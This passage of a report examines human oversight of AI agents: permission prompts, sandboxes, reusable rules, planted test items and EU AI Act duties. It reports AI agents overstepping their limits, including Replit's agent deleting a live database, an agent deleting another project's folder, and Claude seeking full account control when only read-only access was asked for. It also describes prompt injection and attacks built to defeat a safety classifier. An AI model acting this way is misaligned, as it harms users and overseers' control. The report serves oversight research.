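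The overreaching actions were also not attacks. Calling the airport to confirm a flight went beyond the assigned task, but 88% of the people who decided every action approved it, and many users would probably welcome the call. Excluding that action, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, in the table's order.

### How well tested the designs are

The evidence for other designs ranges from experiments with people to proposals that nobody has yet tried on AI oversight.

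| Design | Status | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated screening that leaves fewer prompts | Tested with people | One simulated day of actions |
| Sandboxes and other preset limits | In commercial use | Adoption figures for 21 products |
| Approving a plan instead of each step | In commercial use | Records of how often users reject plans |
| Prompts in which trusted software states an action's effects | Simulated | AI models and simulated people as approvers |
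| Reusable permission rules | Tested with people | Studies of 16 and 113 people |
| Labels showing which text is untrusted and where it came from | Proposed | Academic designs |
| Warnings that interrupt the work | Tested with people | HAT-Lab, which had no clean tasks for comparison |
| Planted test items, breaks, rotation and separate reviewers | Proposed for AI agents | Tests in other kinds of work |

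A sandbox restricts the files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Its main advantage is that it protects the user even when nobody notices an attack. Wang and colleagues found that 16 of 21 agent products let users set such boundaries and 14 accepted written policies. These counts don't measure how well the boundaries or policies work.

Preset limits also depend on someone choosing them well. Wang and colleagues warn that boundaries tend to widen, because each "always allow" adds a permission and nothing later removes it. They trace the deletion of a live database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to a sandbox that gave the agent too much access. A person configuring a sandbox has time to think but doesn't yet know what the agent will try to do.

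### Reusable permission rules

*Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and lets users set reusable rules, each meant to settle many decisions at once. For example, when an agent tries to search a folder, the user can allow searches in that folder only, and ConLeash asks the user again if the agent tries to search elsewhere. Users can also write absolute prohibitions in plain language.

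Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow" buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary buttons, but ConLeash's permissions were narrower. ConLeash handled 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking. In three further tasks, participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45 correctly. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague.

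Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash. Four of the six comparison tasks involved an agent exceeding its permission, but the main results cover the permissions people chose and the interface they liked. They don't include the share of excessive actions that people refused.

The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had agreed to (95.5%), and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six (2.1%). In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder from another project. Auto mode allowed the deletion as a routine local file operation, while ConLeash flagged it because the user's permission covered only the first project.

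The comparison favours ConLeash, because the researchers labelled the sessions using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary. Auto mode checks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, and many of the 291 actions may have been harmless. Flagging an action usually means asking the user whether to allow it. If users refused 60% of such requests, as Yan's participants did when they decided on every action, about 57% of excessive actions would be stopped, compared with the 95.5% that ConLeash flagged.

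Rules can fail by leaving most decisions to the person, as they did in Yan's third group. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133.

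After adjustment for differences between actions, this group stopped 20.1 percentage points fewer overreaching actions than people who decided every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also stopped 14.5 points fewer than the screened group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more. Their "never" rules may have already blocked the actions they would have refused, leaving prompts they were more willing to approve. But this can't explain the lower total, because the 40% in the table includes everything those rules blocked. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the system was already protecting them. Ratings of control were high in all three groups.

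Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment ended, but the difference was similar among the original randomly assigned participants. The session lasted about 11 minutes and participants' own money and messages were not at risk, so people might choose stricter rules in real use.

People seem reluctant to choose "never" even when they would lose nothing by it. Every private-data action in the simulated day was an overreach, yet only 10 of 35 participants prohibited such actions outright. Participants couldn't have known in advance that every such action would be an overreach, and in real life a ban on reading messages might block something useful. A company can instead prohibit an action by default. Anthropic designed its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run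 the command personally.

### Plans, descriptions, labels and warnings

Approving a plan instead of each step is a poor way to catch prompt injection, because the user approves the plan before the agent has read most of its material. If a web page later leads the agent to open the user's mailbox, the approved plan won't show it. The plan is useful against manipulation if software compares each later action with it and stops the agent when an action deviates.

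A prompt can also mislead when the agent writes its own description of what it is about to do. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, had separate, trusted software write the description from the action itself. AI models acting as approvers then caught 98% of attacks instead of 30%, though they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks. Kodathala and colleagues caution that these results do not measure how often people catch attacks.

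In Yan's experiment, people approved many overreaching actions even though every prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, amount or data involved. This is a reason to expect less from people. A person needs an accurate description to make an informed refusal, but the description helps only if the person reads it and thinks the action is wrong.

Labels on untrusted text would give the person evidence about the input. Wang and colleagues found eight academic papers that proposed some form of trust labelling, but none of the 21 products offered it to users. They think it is too demanding for people, who don't normally keep track of where each piece of data came from. When an agent asks to send an email, a simpler version might show the request beside the web page the agent read just before.

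Claude Code already does something similar for the model by adding a warning to the material Claude reads when a scan of outside content finds a likely injection. Showing users that warning might also help, but it could draw their attention away from everything else, as computer-aided marks can.

HAT-Lab's strongest alerts helped people notice manipulation most when the output was easy to check. This suggests that an alert about a suspicious price should show the original fare next to the agent's figure, so people can compare the two at a glance.

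### Planted items, breaks, rotation and separate reviewers

All these designs change what appears on the screen. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that employers must also change how overseers work, because prolonged use of AI agents erodes the attention and skills that oversight needs. They review research from other fields and propose measures based on it, but don't test them on people supervising agents.

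One proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output. An overseer who misses them could take a break, move to another task or receive more training. Other recommendations are scheduled breaks, rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and shifts that divide long tasks among several people. The reviewer should be somebody who doesn't benefit when the agent's work is approved.

Evidence from other jobs supports some of these ideas better than others. Breaks improved detection for Mackworth's watchers but made no clear difference for Buser's baggage screeners, while second readers found extra cancers in mammograms. Having someone other than the user review actions would also remove the temptation to approve them just to finish the work. But this takes another person's time, and someone using a browser agent at home has no colleague to ask.

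Besides providing rest, rotation may help programmers stay better at recognising bad changes, because they still write some code without AI. Unassisted work is slower, however, and the paper has no measurements showing how much of it an overseer would need.

Planting test items has the strongest precedent, since airports already project fake weapons into X-ray images. With AI systems, the difficulty is planting errors safely. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs. In its example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose and the doctor has to notice the error. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because an error planted during live use could cause a real error.

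With that precaution, the result may overstate how often people notice manipulated inputs in ordinary work, because people who know they are in a test may be more attentive. An employer could instead use the method from Anthropic's trial during real work, as long as the fake prompt couldn't trigger any action. A test of whether people notice planted instructions would need a similar safeguard, with the altered page shown to the overseer but not to the working agent.

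### How many planted items a test needs

Suppose a company slips 20 fake dangerous prompts into an overseer's work and the overseer refuses 16. The estimated hit rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the overseer might be excellent or might miss two attacks in five. If the overseer refused 80 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%.

To plan such a test, a company can use

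n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where n is the number of planted items, p is the expected hit rate, and E is the acceptable margin of error. For an expected hit rate of 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 62. Reducing the margin to five points raises n to 246. If the company has no idea what to expect, it should use p = 0.5, which gives 97 items for a ten-point margin.

An overseer who answers 100 prompts a day, one of them planted, would need about five months to encounter 97 planted prompts, and their real hit rate might change in that time. Planting three a day would shorten the test to under seven weeks, but the overseer might learn to expect danger, which would raise the hit rate the test was meant to measure. The calculation also covers only one kind of manipulation. An overseer who refuses fake deletion commands might still miss a forged invoice, and the company would need a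 separate set of items to find out.

Acting on a single miss is also risky when there are few planted items. An overseer with a hit rate of 80% normally misses one planted item in five, so a single miss might justify a short break but not disciplinary action. Three misses in a row are more informative. If the items are independent, that overseer would miss three in a row 0.8% of the time, while one whose hit rate had fallen to 40% would do so about 22% of the time.

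### Surveillance, gaming and lost time

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking an overseer's performance is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could collect the data to schedule breaks and later use it to decide whom to dismiss. One way to limit this risk is to measure the team instead. If each of 20 overseers gets five planted items, the 100 results are enough for a rough team average, but five are too few to judge any one person. The average would be somewhat less precise than one from 100 independent results, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

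Testing overseers with planted prompts is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve it. Overseers can catch a larger share of the planted prompts by refusing more prompts of every kind or by learning what the planted ones look like. Recording refusals of ordinary prompts exposes the first tactic, and replacing the planted prompts regularly makes the second harder. Overseers may also start to treat a real attack as another test and see no urgency in reporting it.

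Planted prompts take up little time. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they decided every action, so 100 fake prompts would take about 13 minutes at that pace. Reading 100 fake documents would take more than eight hours if each took five minutes. Someone also has to write believable items and keep them out of real records.

Other measures deliberately take more time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own decision before they see the AI's, or to name the assumption behind an approval. They note early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them less reliant on AI. Staff who are judged by output would have a reason to rush through these steps, so Mitchell and colleagues also want to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

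### What European law will require

The AI Act will turn some of these design choices into legal duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias.

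Remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't require anyone to measure one. A provider could warn users about automation bias and still supply an interface on which they miss most errors. The warning may not be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer can undo the benefit of a well-designed screen by demanding a decision every ten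 seconds.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

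Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Companies preparing for Article 14 so far have no agreed technical account of what effective oversight involves. The article also covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, which may exclude a browser agent that someone uses to book a flight.

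### Better support for people or more checks by machines

Wang and colleagues argue that people must keep making security decisions because only they know what they want. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug," for example, hasn't said which files are private, and a better model can't recover that information. An attacker who can mislead the agent might also mislead a model that reviews it, but a rule that limits the agent to one folder leaves nothing for a model to interpret.

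Their survey, current to April 2026, found no product that relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and they treat this as evidence from practice. That argument is now weaker because Anthropic made its classifier the default for many Claude Code customers in August and announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans.

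The argument for using machines is that many checks are repetitive and people do them badly. The testers' hit rate fell during long sessions, but the classifier's didn't. The classifier can also compare an action with the user's request. In one case inside Anthropic, it caught Claude trying to use a role with full control of the account after an employee had asked for read-only access to billing data.

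Developers can also improve a machine check after it fails. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created attacks designed to defeat Anthropic's classifier, and Anthropic then strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Real attackers can adapt too, so somebody may still learn how to mislead the reviewer.

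Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for matters that need no judgement, but they don't think better tools remove the need to support people. Explanations and logs help only someone alert enough to use them. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is a hypothesis about training, but it would apply even if automated checks blocked most dangerous commands.

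Both positions allow the work to be divided between software and people. Software can check every command against fixed limits, while people decide who may receive a file or how much the agent may spend. Results from the screened group in Yan's experiment suggest that people may still approve too much even when a machine picks out the right question for them. Handing routine checks to a machine also leaves reviewers with less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983, because operators who step in only when the machine fails must handle the hardest cases with little recent experience.
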